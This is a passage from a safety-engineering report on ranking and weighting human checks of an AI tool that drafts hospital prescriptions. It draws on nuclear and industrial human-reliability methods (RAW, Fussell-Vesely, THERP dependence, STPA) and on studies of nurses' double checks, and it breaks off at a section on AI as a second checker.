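- Damage: 0 for none, 1 for a delay, 2 for serious harm to one patient, and 3 for serious harm to many.
- Safeguards: 0 if the step weakens none, and otherwise the same scale as for configuration.

| Review step | Hazard | Direct action | Configuration | Damage | Safeguards | Total |
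|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Chief pharmacist approves a new version | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 5.3 Clinical lead suspends the tool | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4.1 Nurse goes through the list with the patient | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3.1 Pharmacist checks doses and interactions | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 5.1 Medication safety pharmacist audits 50 prescriptions | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
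| 2.1 Doctor compares the draft with the treatment | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2.2 Doctor signs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3.2 Pharmacist releases the prescription | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Approving new versions scores 3 for safeguards because a new version could loosen the tool's built-in dose limits for everyone. This step ranks first, which is reasonable, although many hospitals would treat it as an administrative matter. The two clicks rank last because a missing click only causes a delay.

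The doctor's comparison ranks sixth out of eight, which is too low. It scores 1 on the direct action scale because a pharmacist and a nurse come after her, but neither can catch the 20 restarted drugs a year. If the hospital analysed only the steps that score 7 or more, it would leave hers out.

Henderson calls such cut-offs arbitrary, and he has seen other problems with scoring in workshops on industrial sites. A group's interpretation of a question can drift during a day. Participants can raise the scores of tasks that worry them for other reasons, such as lost production. They can also debate whether something is a 1 or a 2 for so long that they use up time meant for the analysis.

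The Energy Institute advises analysts to study a low-scoring task if they have a good reason, and to write the reason down. Practitioners warn against adjusting the scores until the task they want scores high enough, because that hides the real reason for choosing it.

The hospital could also change what it scores. Henderson and Hunter (2018), in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, suggest multiplying a score for the hazard by a score for how little protection exists. Their example is an operator responding to a high-level alarm on a storage tank. The step scores 1 if an automatic trip would stop the flow anyway, and 2 if the tank has no trip, because only the operator could then prevent an overflow. Handing paperwork back to the tanker driver scores 0. Henderson and Hunter were not yet using the method formally when they described it.

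This screening method would work for the prescriptions if the analyst scored each kind of error separately. A step scores 1 if an automatic block would stop the error, 2 if other people could catch it, and 3 if nothing else could. The doctor's comparison then scores 2 for wrong doses and 3 for restarted drugs. These scores only rank the steps. Estimating how much more one step matters than another requires numerical importance measures, which depend on error rates.

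### Starting from the harm

All these schemes begin with a list of tasks. Henderson prefers to begin with the accidents in a site's safety report and ask a group of experienced staff which tasks could start each one, prevent it or limit the damage. Every task on the list has a known link to an accident, so the list needs no cut-off score. Henderson bases this preference on experience of running both kinds of workshop, not on a controlled comparison.

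For the hospital, one accident might be "a patient bleeds at home because the AI restarted a blood thinner". The group would need only minutes to trace this to the doctor's comparison. Another might be "a new version doubles the dose of a children's medicine, and nobody notices for a month". The group would trace this to the approval of new versions, the monthly audit and the suspension of the tool.

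A safety report covers only some possible accidents, so a group that works from one can miss a task that matters only in an accident the report leaves out. This is a bigger problem for AI than for a refinery, because refineries have decades of accident reports to draw on and a new AI tool has none. Henderson and Hunter have found it effective to combine methods by identifying tasks from the hazards, then scoring them to decide which to study first. A hospital could finish by checking its full task table for steps that none of the listed accidents involves.

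### The FDA's decision points

FDA also screens by consequence, but it uses yes-or-no questions instead of calculating a total. A manufacturer starts with a use-related risk analysis, a table of every task users do with the device. For each task, the table lists the hazards that could arise, whether the task is critical, and how the manufacturer has shown that its risk controls work.

FDA's final guidance of 29 May 2026, in use since 1 August, adds four decision points about what to submit. Fiala and Maiorana explain them as follows:

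- **A.** Is this a change to a device that FDA has already authorised, or can the company reuse evidence from a product of its own with a similar interface? If yes, go to B. If no, go to C.
- **B.** Does anything change in the interface, the users, the uses, the places of use, the training or the labelling? If no, a short summary is enough. If yes, go to C.
- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change to an existing device add or affect any? If no, the company explains why in writing. If yes, go to D.
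- **D.** Given the history of the interface, its complexity and the existing risk controls, does FDA need new validation tests? If no, the company gives its reasons. If yes, it submits a full report with the test results.

For example, if a manufacturer enlarges the reservoir of an implanted drug pump and the doctor programs the pump as before, the change affects no critical task and the process ends at C with a written explanation. If the manufacturer instead replaces the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen, the change affects critical tasks on a complex interface where users are known to have made errors, so FDA wants new tests.

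Point D partly addresses industry's complaint that the 2022 draft would widen testing, since a company can now admit that a task is critical and still argue that another test would add nothing. But it also reduces certainty. Fiala and Maiorana say the considerations at D have no fixed order of importance, and FDA has declined to define a complex interface, partly because AI and adaptive software keep changing what counts as complex.

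A hospital could borrow the sequence for its own checks. Each "no" comes with a written reason that someone can challenge later, which is more useful than an unexplained score of 6. But the hospital would have to change point B, because the lesion software with the new algorithm exits there, before anyone has asked about critical tasks. For AI review, B should also cover whether the model now makes different errors. The FDA categories cover only what a company sends to the agency, and FDA still expects human factors work on devices that need no new test data.

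### What STPA finds that a score does not

Scoring assumes that the list of steps is complete and that the person doing each step is in a position to do it well. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson sets out in *Engineering a Safer World*, can be used to test both assumptions. Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, gives commands to a process, receives feedback from it, and acts on a picture of its condition. An accident can follow when that picture is wrong, even if every component works.

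The analyst first names the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. For every control action, the analyst then asks what hazard follows if the controller:

- does not provide it when safety requires it;
- provides it when it is unsafe;
- provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Wherever an answer is dangerous, the analyst looks for reasons a sensible controller might act that way. Safety researchers already use the method on automation. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, for example, Lynas and Haight assessed it alongside traditional methods on remote-controlled and autonomous mining.

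The clinical lead can suspend the prescribing tool. If the tool is restarting stopped drugs and the lead doesn't suspend it, it will keep restarting them. Even a careful lead might fail to act, because the incident reports and audit results the lead relies on would not reveal this fault. The doctor's decision to stop the drug is not in the records. The suspension step scored 10 on the five questions, which correctly marks it as important but doesn't show that the lead would lack the information to act on this fault.

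The diagram also suggests a remedy. Doctors correct the draft whenever they notice a restarted drug, but the workflow has no step for reporting those corrections to the clinical lead. Sending the lead a monthly count would provide that feedback. No scoring scheme would have produced this idea, because scoring covers only the tasks in the table, and the missing feedback isn't a task.

The other three questions bring up different problems. If the lead suspends the tool without warning, doctors have to write about 27 prescriptions a day by hand and may make errors of their own. If the lead waits for the next audit, a month's patients may go home with prescriptions affected by the fault. If the lead switches the tool back on because the supplier reports a repair, but nobody has tested it, the fault may return.

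STPA doesn't rank its findings by importance. It also asks four questions about each step, so a workflow with eight review steps produces 32 questions before the analyst starts looking for causes. An analyst can reasonably draw the control diagram for the whole workflow, to find missing links, and ask the four questions only about steps already selected using a score or an accident scenario.

### When everything is critical

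Analysts can also screen out too few tasks. In *Linking task analysis with other process safety activities*, Brazier observes that a very high proportion of tasks on a hazardous site are arguably safety critical. He lists more than 30 tasks connected with pressure in just one section of a plant, all of which could qualify.

Henderson and Hunter use the example of unloading a ship to show why a procedure should not mark every step as critical. They are answering an objection they often hear, that every step matters and people should do all of them carefully. An operator who forgets to take out a locking pin loses some time because the loading arm won't move, while one who leaves a drain valve open may cause a spill. If the procedure marks both steps as critical, operators can't tell from the marks where to take most care. A prescribing screen that requires a separate confirmation for every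 line of every draft has the same weakness.

Brazier's second test for shortening his list is whether detailed task analysis would help. Such analysis works well for jobs with a clear start and finish and separate steps, such as starting up a plant. It works badly for continuous control, responding to signals and making decisions, which it tends to oversimplify. For those he recommends other methods, such as assessing the design of screens and alarms. This is a problem for AI review, which consists largely of interpreting information and making decisions. The doctor's comparison is critical, but the hospital may learn less from dividing it into ever smaller operations than from studying what her screen shows her.

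### The alert that nobody switched back on

The Energy Institute reports that, when listing tasks, practitioners tend to overlook maintenance, inspection and testing, often because these tasks have no written procedure, and can also miss work done by specialist contractors. HSE instructs its inspectors, in *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021), that a list drawn only from existing procedures is not sufficient. Brazier adds that each protective device creates more tasks, because somebody has to test it, calibrate it and sometimes override it. If a technician forgets to reconnect an automatic trip after a test, the site loses a protection that everyone believes it has.

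The hospital's table has such a gap. Suppose its prescribing software warns doctors and pharmacists about dangerous drug interactions, and a contractor mutes the warnings while updating the drug database. Somebody has to switch them back on, but the table has no row for that job. On the hospital's scales, it scores 3 for hazard, 1 for direct action, and 3 each for configuration, damage and safeguards. The total is 13, the same as for approving a new version of the model.

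Whether such a job scores high depends on how the scheme treats rare tasks. Henderson found that when frequent tasks get more points, maintenance ranks near the bottom, because people do it once a quarter or less. One scheme in the Energy Institute's guidance instead gives the most points to tasks that an operator does less than once a month, because they are unfamiliar. The five questions from 1999 don't cover frequency. This may help explain why HSE's *Evaluation report on OTO 1999/092 Human factors assessment of safety critical tasks*, based on a trial at the Leadon oil field development, found them useful for maintenance as well as operations.

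Restoring an alert should score higher because it is done rarely. A doctor who skips one comparison endangers one patient, and she can still make the comparison on the next draft. A contractor who forgets to turn the alerts back on leaves them off for every patient until somebody notices, and staff are unlikely to notice a warning that doesn't appear. The analyst can find similar tasks by asking, for each safeguard, who can switch it off and who confirms that it is back on.

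## Calculating what is lost when a step is omitted

Screening can show a hospital which review steps to study first, but not how many more patients would be harmed if staff stopped doing one. Nuclear engineers calculate a similar figure for the tasks of reactor operators. They estimate how often accidents would happen with everyone working as usual, then repeat the estimate assuming that one person always fails at one task, and compare the results.

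### How the US nuclear regulator ranks human actions

A reactor's owner sometimes wants to change what its operators do, for instance by having someone open a valve that used to open automatically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews such changes and wants to spend most of its staff's time on the riskiest. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory published a method for this in NRC's *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (2000). The method now appears in NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions*. In August 2026, NRC still listed the 2007 revision as the latest.

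The main measure of risk is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the core. When the owner supplies risk figures, the review has four steps:

1. A risk analyst calculates how much the whole change, including any new equipment, would raise core damage frequency. The size of the increase and the plant's existing risk put the change in Region I (high), II or III (low). NRC generally does not permit changes in Region I.
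2. The analyst calculates the importance of the human action itself, which gives a provisional level of review.
3. Reviewers consider what the numbers may leave out, such as a new responsibility, less time to act or a different screen. They can move the action up or down one level.
4. They combine the results and settle on a Level I, II or III review.

The boundaries in the second step depend mainly on what core damage frequency would be if the operator never performed the action.

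| Level | Core damage frequency if the operator never acts | Human factors review |
|---|---|---|
| I | Above roughly 1 in 10,000 a year | Detailed, from task analysis and staffing to tests with operators and later monitoring |
| II | Roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year | Similar subjects in less depth |
| III | Below roughly 1 in 100,000 a year | Usually only a check that the action belongs at this level |

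An action can also reach a higher level because it accounts for a large share of the plant's present risk.

The NRC continues past the first step for two reasons. Better equipment can hide a riskier human task, and an owner may replace a reliable automatic device with a person whom the calculation only assumes is reliable. The second problem is familiar from AI. A hospital that lets software draft prescriptions because "a doctor checks every one" has assumed that the doctor catches the errors. Setting the doctor's failure rate to 100 per cent shows how much depends on that assumption.

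For a temporary change, NRC multiplies the added risk by the time it will last. A result above 5 in a million puts the change in Region I, and one below 5 in 10 million puts it in Region III. A change that adds 1 in 100,000 a year therefore falls in Region II if it lasts a month, but in Region III if it lasts two weeks. NRC warns that strict use of this rule could allow a large rise in risk for a short time. It also warns that repeated requests add up, so a hospital that drops a check for a month every winter should count all the winters together.

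### Two measures of importance

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the risk with a step omitted, divided by the present risk:

RAW = R(step omitted) / R(now)

A RAW of 1 means that omitting the step leaves the risk unchanged, and a RAW of 3 means that omitting it triples the risk. The proposal from 2000 subtracted the present risk instead of dividing by it. At a single site both versions rank the steps in the same order, but managers may find the difference easier to use because it is the number of extra people harmed.

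Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of present risk that would vanish if the step never failed:

FV = (R(now) − R(step perfect)) / R(now)

The NRC calculates FV by adding up the frequencies of the accident sequences that include a failure of the action, then dividing by the total frequency of all accident sequences. For the hospital's checks, this gives the same answer as the formula above. A single action can have a high FV even in a reactor with extensive automatic protection. INEEL's *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2001) cites an earlier NRC review in which one human action was sometimes involved in as much as 40 per cent of core damage frequency, an FV of 0.4.

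The 2000 proposal relied on RAW to rank human actions. The NRC later added FV to catch actions that people already fail at so often that omitting them would make little difference. Human review becomes such an action when it decays into rubber-stamping.

### Three checks on a prescription

In the invented hospital's 10,000 drafts a year, the doctor, pharmacist and nurse could all catch the 200 serious dose errors and interactions, but only the doctor could catch the 20 restarted drugs.

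The analyst also needs each reviewer's miss probability, which is the chance that the reviewer lets through a serious error that reaches them. Suppose it is 0.7 for the doctor, 0.2 for the pharmacist and 0.5 for the nurse. A real hospital would have to measure these figures, for example by planting known errors among its cases.

A dose error or interaction reaches the patient only if all three reviewers miss it, which happens 200 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 14 times a year. Only the doctor can catch a restarted drug, and the doctor misses 20 × 0.7 = 14 of these a year. In total, 28 serious errors a year reach patients.

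Multiplying the probabilities assumes zero dependence, meaning that one reviewer's failure does not make the next one's more likely. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the same multiplication for a person and an AI system looking for the same hazard. If the person catches 80 per cent of hazards and the AI catches 60 per cent, together they miss 8 per cent, while the person alone would miss 20 per cent. These figures are projections, and they hold only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

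To omit a step, the analyst sets its miss probability to 1. To make it perfect, the analyst sets it to 0.

| Review step | Errors a year if omitted | Extra errors | RAW | Errors a year if perfect | FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 40 | 12 | 1.43 | 0 | 1 |
| Pharmacist | 84 | 56 | 3 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Nurse | 42 | 14 | 1.5 | 14 | 0.5 |

The pharmacist's check has the highest RAW and the doctor's has the lowest. If the hospital had to drop one of the three checks for a month, RAW would be the right measure for choosing which. Dropping the doctor's check would let through about one extra error, while dropping the pharmacist's would let through nearly five. But the doctor's check has the highest FV, because every error that reaches a patient has got past her.

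A better AI model could hide the loss of a check. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors of each kind, and the hospital drops the nurse's check at the same time. The total falls from 28 to 21, which looks like an improvement, but it would have fallen to 14 if the hospital had kept the check.

### Why a rubber stamp looks unimportant

The doctor's RAW is low because she does the check badly. All 220 errors have to pass her, and the pharmacist and nurse would miss 40 of them if she did no check, so the number that now get through is 40 times her miss probability. Her RAW is 40 divided by that number, or 1 divided by her miss probability. If she approved every draft unread, her RAW would fall to 1, because omitting a check she was already not doing would let no more errors through.

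Suppose the hospital requires a miss probability of 0.1 from the doctor, and she achieves it whenever she reads a draft properly. On a busy ward she reads one draft in three and approves the rest unread. She misses the two-thirds of errors that are in the unread drafts and a tenth of the remaining third, so her overall miss probability is 0.7. If she read every draft, 4 serious errors a year would reach patients instead of 28.

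| Review step | RAW now | RAW if the doctor performs as required |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.43 | 10 |
| Pharmacist | 3 | 3 |
| Nurse | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Her check goes from least to most important, although neither the workflow nor the AI has changed. Restoring it prevents 24 errors a year, while perfecting either of the other checks would prevent only 14.

A manager who sees only the first column might give the doctor less time for reviews, since they appear to achieve little. The doctor would then read even fewer drafts, and her RAW would fall again. To decide which checks to protect, the hospital should calculate RAW with every step at its required performance, and consider it alongside FV at current performance. A low current RAW with a high FV suggests that a check is worth repairing. FV is not enough by itself, because the pharmacist and the nurse both have an FV of 0.5, although omitting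 the pharmacist's check would let through four times as many extra errors as omitting the nurse's.

Calculating RAW at required performance is an extension for AI review. NRC's formula starts from the failure probability in the plant's own risk model. But NRC recognises the extreme case, where an owner's model assumes that operators always fail at an action. Reviewers should not automatically give such an action the lowest level, because it may still be important.

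A weakness of the extension is that somebody has to choose the required performance. If the hospital demanded that the doctor miss only 1 error in 100, her RAW would rise to 100 even without evidence that doctors can perform that well. A defensible requirement is one that doctors have met in realistic conditions, with a normal caseload and the usual screen.

### Severity, false alarms and delay

A simple count of errors ignores severity, so the analyst multiplies the number of each kind of error by a weight for how bad it is. Suppose the restarted drugs are mostly blood thinners that the doctor stopped after a bleed, and the hospital considers restarting one ten times as bad as a typical dose error. With the doctor at her present 0.7, the total harm is 14 + 140 = 154 points. Omitting the doctor's check raises it to 220, the pharmacist's to 210 and the nurse's to 168. The RAWs are 1.43, 1.36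 and 1.09, so the doctor's check now ranks first even though she does it badly.

The doctor ranks above the pharmacist once the weight is a little over 8. A committee that can't agree between 10 and 20 doesn't need to, because both give the same order, but choosing between 5 and 10 changes it. It would be wise to settle the weights before anyone sees the ranking, for the same reason that analysts shouldn't adjust screening scores to get a task they want onto the list.

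Reviewers can also cause harm by objecting to something that was right. The full total is the weighted harm from missed errors plus the harm from false alarms and delay. Using unweighted errors again, suppose the nurse's questions worry some patients so much that they stop taking drugs they need, and this seriously harms 20 of them a year. The total is now 48. Without the nurse it would be 42, so her check has a RAW of 0.88 and patients would be slightly safer without it. But a perfect nurse, who caught every error and never put a patient off a necessary drug, would bring the total down to 14. That gives an FV of 0.71, which is a good reason to redesign the conversation before considering whether to abolish it.

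The harm from missing a step depends on what happens by default, which can include delay. The figure of 84 for the pharmacist applies if prescriptions go out unchecked. If the software instead holds them until another pharmacist is free, the errors stay at 28, but patients wait for their medicines. If waiting seriously harmed more than about one patient in 180, holding the prescriptions would be worse than letting them all through.

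### Rare failures, shared failures and borrowed thresholds

Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025), in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, report two criticisms of NRC's method. In a pilot of a faster licensing process, the method gave far more conservative results than other risk assessments. But it may also miss safety-critical actions with low frequencies or importance values, such as returning valves to their proper position after a test.

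Some evidence suggests that such slips matter. INEEL reviewed 48 significant events at nuclear plants, 37 of which involved human performance, and identified 270 human errors. Latent errors, which people make before an event and nobody discovers until it occurs, were four times as common as errors made during the response. The contractor who mutes the hospital's interaction warnings and forgets to restore them makes a latent error.

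Approving new versions of the AI model shows how an average can hide a rare failure. Suppose a faulty version arrives once in five years, makes an error later reviewers can't see, and seriously harms 50 patients before somebody finds the cause. If nobody tested new versions, an average of 10 patients a year would be harmed this way. If the chief pharmacist's tests miss 30 per cent of faulty versions, the average is 3. Those 3 and the 28 errors from single prescriptions make the present total 31, and omitting the approval step raises it to 38. The RAW is only 1.23, lower than for any of the three checks on single prescriptions.

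The NRC addresses a similar problem with a second measure of risk, large early release frequency, which covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early in the accident. Its limits are generally a tenth of those for core damage. A hospital could likewise keep a separate count of events that seriously harm ten or more patients. On that count, approving new versions has a RAW of 3.3, and the doctor, pharmacist and nurse each have a RAW of 1, because none of them can see the fault.

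Omitting several steps together can also do more harm than the sum of omitting each one alone. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises NRC, pointed out in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that a group of components may be significant although no single member is. Checks made by people can behave similarly. Omitting the pharmacist's check adds 56 errors a year and omitting the nurse's adds 14, but a software fault that prevents both checks by hiding the patients' records adds 126. An analyst should therefore also calculate RAW for any group of steps that a single decision or breakdown could remove.

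The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considered the definitions of importance somewhat arbitrary, and found that different users set different thresholds. In one scheme, a component was highly significant if its FV exceeded 0.1, if its RAW exceeded 100, or if its FV exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2. By that standard, all three of the hospital's checks are highly significant. This is because the hospital has only three reviewers, so each accounts for a large share of the risk, whereas a plant has so many components that each usually accounts for a small one. The hospital would therefore learn more from ranking its checks by importance than from applying a threshold meant for plants.

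New reactor designs have made the NRC's own measures harder to apply. In a companion presentation, *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, Mortenson and Kovesdi call the current guidance very out of date and note that some new designs may not have a core damage frequency. Some developers plan more automation and fewer human actions, but Mortenson and Kovesdi argue that important human actions will remain. They count as important any action, including maintenance, that directly affects a system the plant's safety analysis relies on.

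The NRC finished new licensing rules for advanced reactors in March 2026 (*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, Nuclear News, 2026). Under the accompanying guidance, the depth of a human factors review depends on a design's safety significance, its novelty and what it demands of people. The NRC is also updating its guidance on changes to important human actions (Morrow and Hughes Green, *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, 2026). Because the guidance is still changing, it is safer for AI review to borrow the principle of matching effort to importance than the particular thresholds.

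### Are the numbers good enough?

For a new AI tool, the initial miss probabilities are guesses. Better data would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Even for reactors, the NRC accepted in 2000 that the numbers are too uncertain to be the only basis for assigning a change to a risk region.

The ranking of the checks may be reliable even when the individual figures are not. NRC suggests varying a failure probability across its plausible range to see whether the action's importance changes. It also notes that a mistake in the probability moves RAW and FV in opposite directions, so using both gives some protection against such mistakes. If the nurse misses 90 per cent of errors rather than the assumed 50, her RAW falls from 1.5 to 1.07 but her FV rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

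The table below varies only the doctor's miss probability. The pharmacist's RAW is 3 and the nurse's is 1.5 throughout.

| Doctor's miss probability | Serious errors a year | Doctor's RAW | Her place among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | First |
| 0.3 | 12 | 3.33 | First |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | Second |
| 0.7 | 28 | 1.43 | Third |
| 0.9 | 36 | 1.11 | Third |

The doctor drops from first to second place when she misses more than a third of errors, and to third when she misses more than two-thirds. Her present miss rate of 0.7 is just above the second boundary, so her last place should not carry much weight. The pharmacist stays ahead of the nurse whatever the doctor's miss rate, and the doctor's FV is 1 in every row. If the hospital can properly measure only one reviewer's miss rate, it should measure the doctor's.

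Her first place at required performance is much more secure because it doesn't depend on how many stopped drugs the AI restarts. The hospital is less likely to know that figure than any other, since nobody records those decisions. Her RAW is 10 whether the AI restarts no drugs or 100 a year, while the pharmacist's falls from 5 to 1.67.

Current British guidance covers people who knowingly skip a check, which addresses another objection, that error probabilities describe only honest mistakes. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, expects operators of nuclear sites to analyse violations as well as errors, and defines a violation as a deliberate but not malicious departure from a rule. A doctor who approves drafts unread to get through a busy shift fits that definition.

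The reason for an omission doesn't change the resulting harm, but it does affect the estimate of how often omissions happen. If the hospital tests the doctor in a quiet room, where she reads every draft, it will measure a miss probability of 0.1 and never discover the 0.7. A fixed probability doesn't describe sabotage well, because someone who wants a bad prescription to get through can wait until the pharmacist is away.

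Multiplying miss probabilities can also give implausibly low figures. Five checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss only 1 in 100,000, if their misses are independent. ONR advises its inspectors to look closely at claims of human reliability better than that.

ONR does not think every safety case needs numbers, and it is wary of sites using them to avoid studying a task. A site may argue that its total risk would be acceptable even if people failed every time. ONR accepts this argument only if the analysts have found all the errors and dependencies, and it still expects the site to make reasonable improvements. Suppose the hospital found that it would meet its safety target even without the nurse's check. If the type on the printed list of medicines is too small for patients to read, the hospital should still enlarge it.

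## When one check weakens another

The estimate of 28 serious errors a year assumes that the two checks are independent, so that the pharmacist catches errors the doctor has missed as reliably as any others. That is unlikely. The pharmacist sees the doctor's signature and may take it to mean that the doctor compared the draft with the record. If both of them read the same AI summary of the patient's stay, a wrong kidney result in the summary misleads them both. They may also miss the same error because neither knows the fact that would reveal it.

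### Five levels of dependence

The usual formulas for dependence come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for nuclear plants that Swain and Guttmann set out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst starts with N, the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing earlier affects them. If an earlier task has failed, the analyst chooses a level of dependence, which gives a weight *a* to certain failure:

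Chance of failure after an earlier failure = *a* + (1 − *a*) × N

The weight is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. For the pharmacist, N is 0.2. The last column below keeps the doctor's miss probability at 0.7 and the nurse's at 0.5, and includes the 14 restarted drugs that the doctor misses.

| Dependence | Formula | Pharmacist's miss probability after the doctor misses | Serious errors a year |
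|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.2 | 28 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.24 | 31 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.31 | 36 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.6 | 56 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 84 |

With complete dependence, the total is the same as if the hospital had no pharmacist's check at all.

The weights have no documented basis. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weights were between 20 and 100 per cent. Dependence tended to be stronger when both actions used the same area of the interface.

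These results are preliminary. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 trials, and Yang and Park had to assume a value for N. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, which probably pushes the estimates up. For now, a hospital should use the five levels to test how much its results depend on assuming that checks are independent. It should not treat any of the levels as a measurement of its own staff.

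### When a signature does more harm than good

If the pharmacist's dependence on the doctor is high, 42 of the 200 dose errors and interactions reach patients (200 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). Adding the 14 restarted drugs gives 56.

If the hospital abolishes the doctor's check and signature, the pharmacist knows that nobody has looked at the draft and goes back to missing only one error in five. Then 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20 dose errors and interactions reach patients, along with all 20 restarted drugs, or 40 in all. Patients would be safer without the signature, even though the doctor catches 30 per cent of the errors.

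This result depends on several assumptions:

- Removing the signature really does restore the pharmacist's miss probability to 0.2.
- The nurse is equally careful in both cases, and does not depend on the doctor or the pharmacist.
- The doctor still misses 70 per cent of errors.
- Every serious error counts the same.

The assumption about the nurse matters least. If her dependence on the pharmacist is also high, her miss probability rises to 0.75, and the totals become 77 with the signature and 50 without it.

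Repairing the doctor's check is much better than abolishing it. For errors that both can catch, the doctor's signature does harm only if she and the pharmacist together miss more than the pharmacist would miss alone. Here they miss 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of these errors, against 0.2 for the pharmacist alone. If the doctor read every draft and missed only one error in ten, the pair would miss at most 0.1, however blindly the pharmacist trusted her. The total would then be 8 errors a year, even with high dependence.

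Weighting errors by severity can reverse the result. If restarting a drug is ten times as bad as a typical dose error, the harm is 42 + 140 = 182 points with the signature and 20 + 200 = 220 without it. The signature is worth keeping once a restart is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a typical dose error, because it comes with the only check that can catch a restarted drug.

The cause of the dependence also matters, because a nominal check is worse than none only if it leads somebody else to check less well. Some drug interactions are so obscure that the doctor and the pharmacist would both miss them even if they never saw each other's work. Such interactions can make the doctor's check useless but not harmful, since the pharmacist would have missed them anyway.

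### Do people check less when someone else is checking?

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only a team score made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the partners did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and the pairs found more failures.

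Those partners worked at the same time, whereas the pharmacist works after the doctor. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested checks done in sequence. Participants searched blurred, mammogram-like images for a rare letter E among similar Fs. In one experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and nobody reduced their effort. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than expected from two independent inspectors.

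In the other experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images. The last quarter contained nine targets but had no marks, as if a reliable colleague had stopped paying attention. Of these tests, this one is closest to the pharmacist's situation. Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image over the whole session, compared with almost 9 for first inspectors. But in the last quarter they found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets, hardly fewer than the 3.21 that people working alone found. In THERP's terms, this is low dependence at most.

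Cymek found a much larger drop in effort in an earlier study in which the second inspectors had other tasks to do at the same time. Working conditions in a busy pharmacy are probably closer to those in that study than to those in a quiet laboratory with one task.

### Double checks in hospitals

A randomised simulation trial published in March 2026 tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals by planting errors among the medicines they gave. Nurses checking alone detected 66.3 per cent of the errors. With independent double checks, in which two nurses check separately, they detected 77.7 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 89 per cent. THERP's formula for high dependence predicts 77.5 per cent, assuming each nurse in a pair detects errors as well as a nurse checking alone.

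The close match is partly luck, because the average combines two very different groups. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2 to 82.5 per cent. Nurses with less than five years' experience went from 73.0 to 67.0 per cent, a fall small enough to be due to chance. The less experienced nurses also detected 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. They seem to have relaxed because someone else would check after them. THERP's formulas leave out this effect because they adjust only the later check. In the invented hospital, the doctor may be approving drafts without reading them partly because she knows a pharmacist will check after her.

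An earlier simulation trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found that double checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many.

Double checks on hospital wards are rarely independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 got an independent one. For another 3,296, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the expected dose. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. The mandatory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

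Errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71) when a double check was optional and nurses chose to do one. Nurses may check more seriously when they have decided for themselves that a dose needs it. More careful nurses may also ask for more checks, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

Records show little of this, as with the paired signatures in the intensive care unit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and how to improve compliance. They caution that studies often count recorded checks without establishing whether the checks were independent.

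*Outdated, overused and ineffective* reports on the removal of a mandatory double check for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase. If the checks had been doing harm, as the signature does in the calculation, errors would probably have fallen. The lack of an increase fits better with checks that added little.

None of these studies found pairs doing clearly worse than one person. They do give good reason to expect that a second check will add less than multiplication predicts, and sometimes nothing. The calculated result of 56 errors against 40 can happen when the first check is poor and trust in it is high, but nobody has shown that it is common.

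### AI as the second checker

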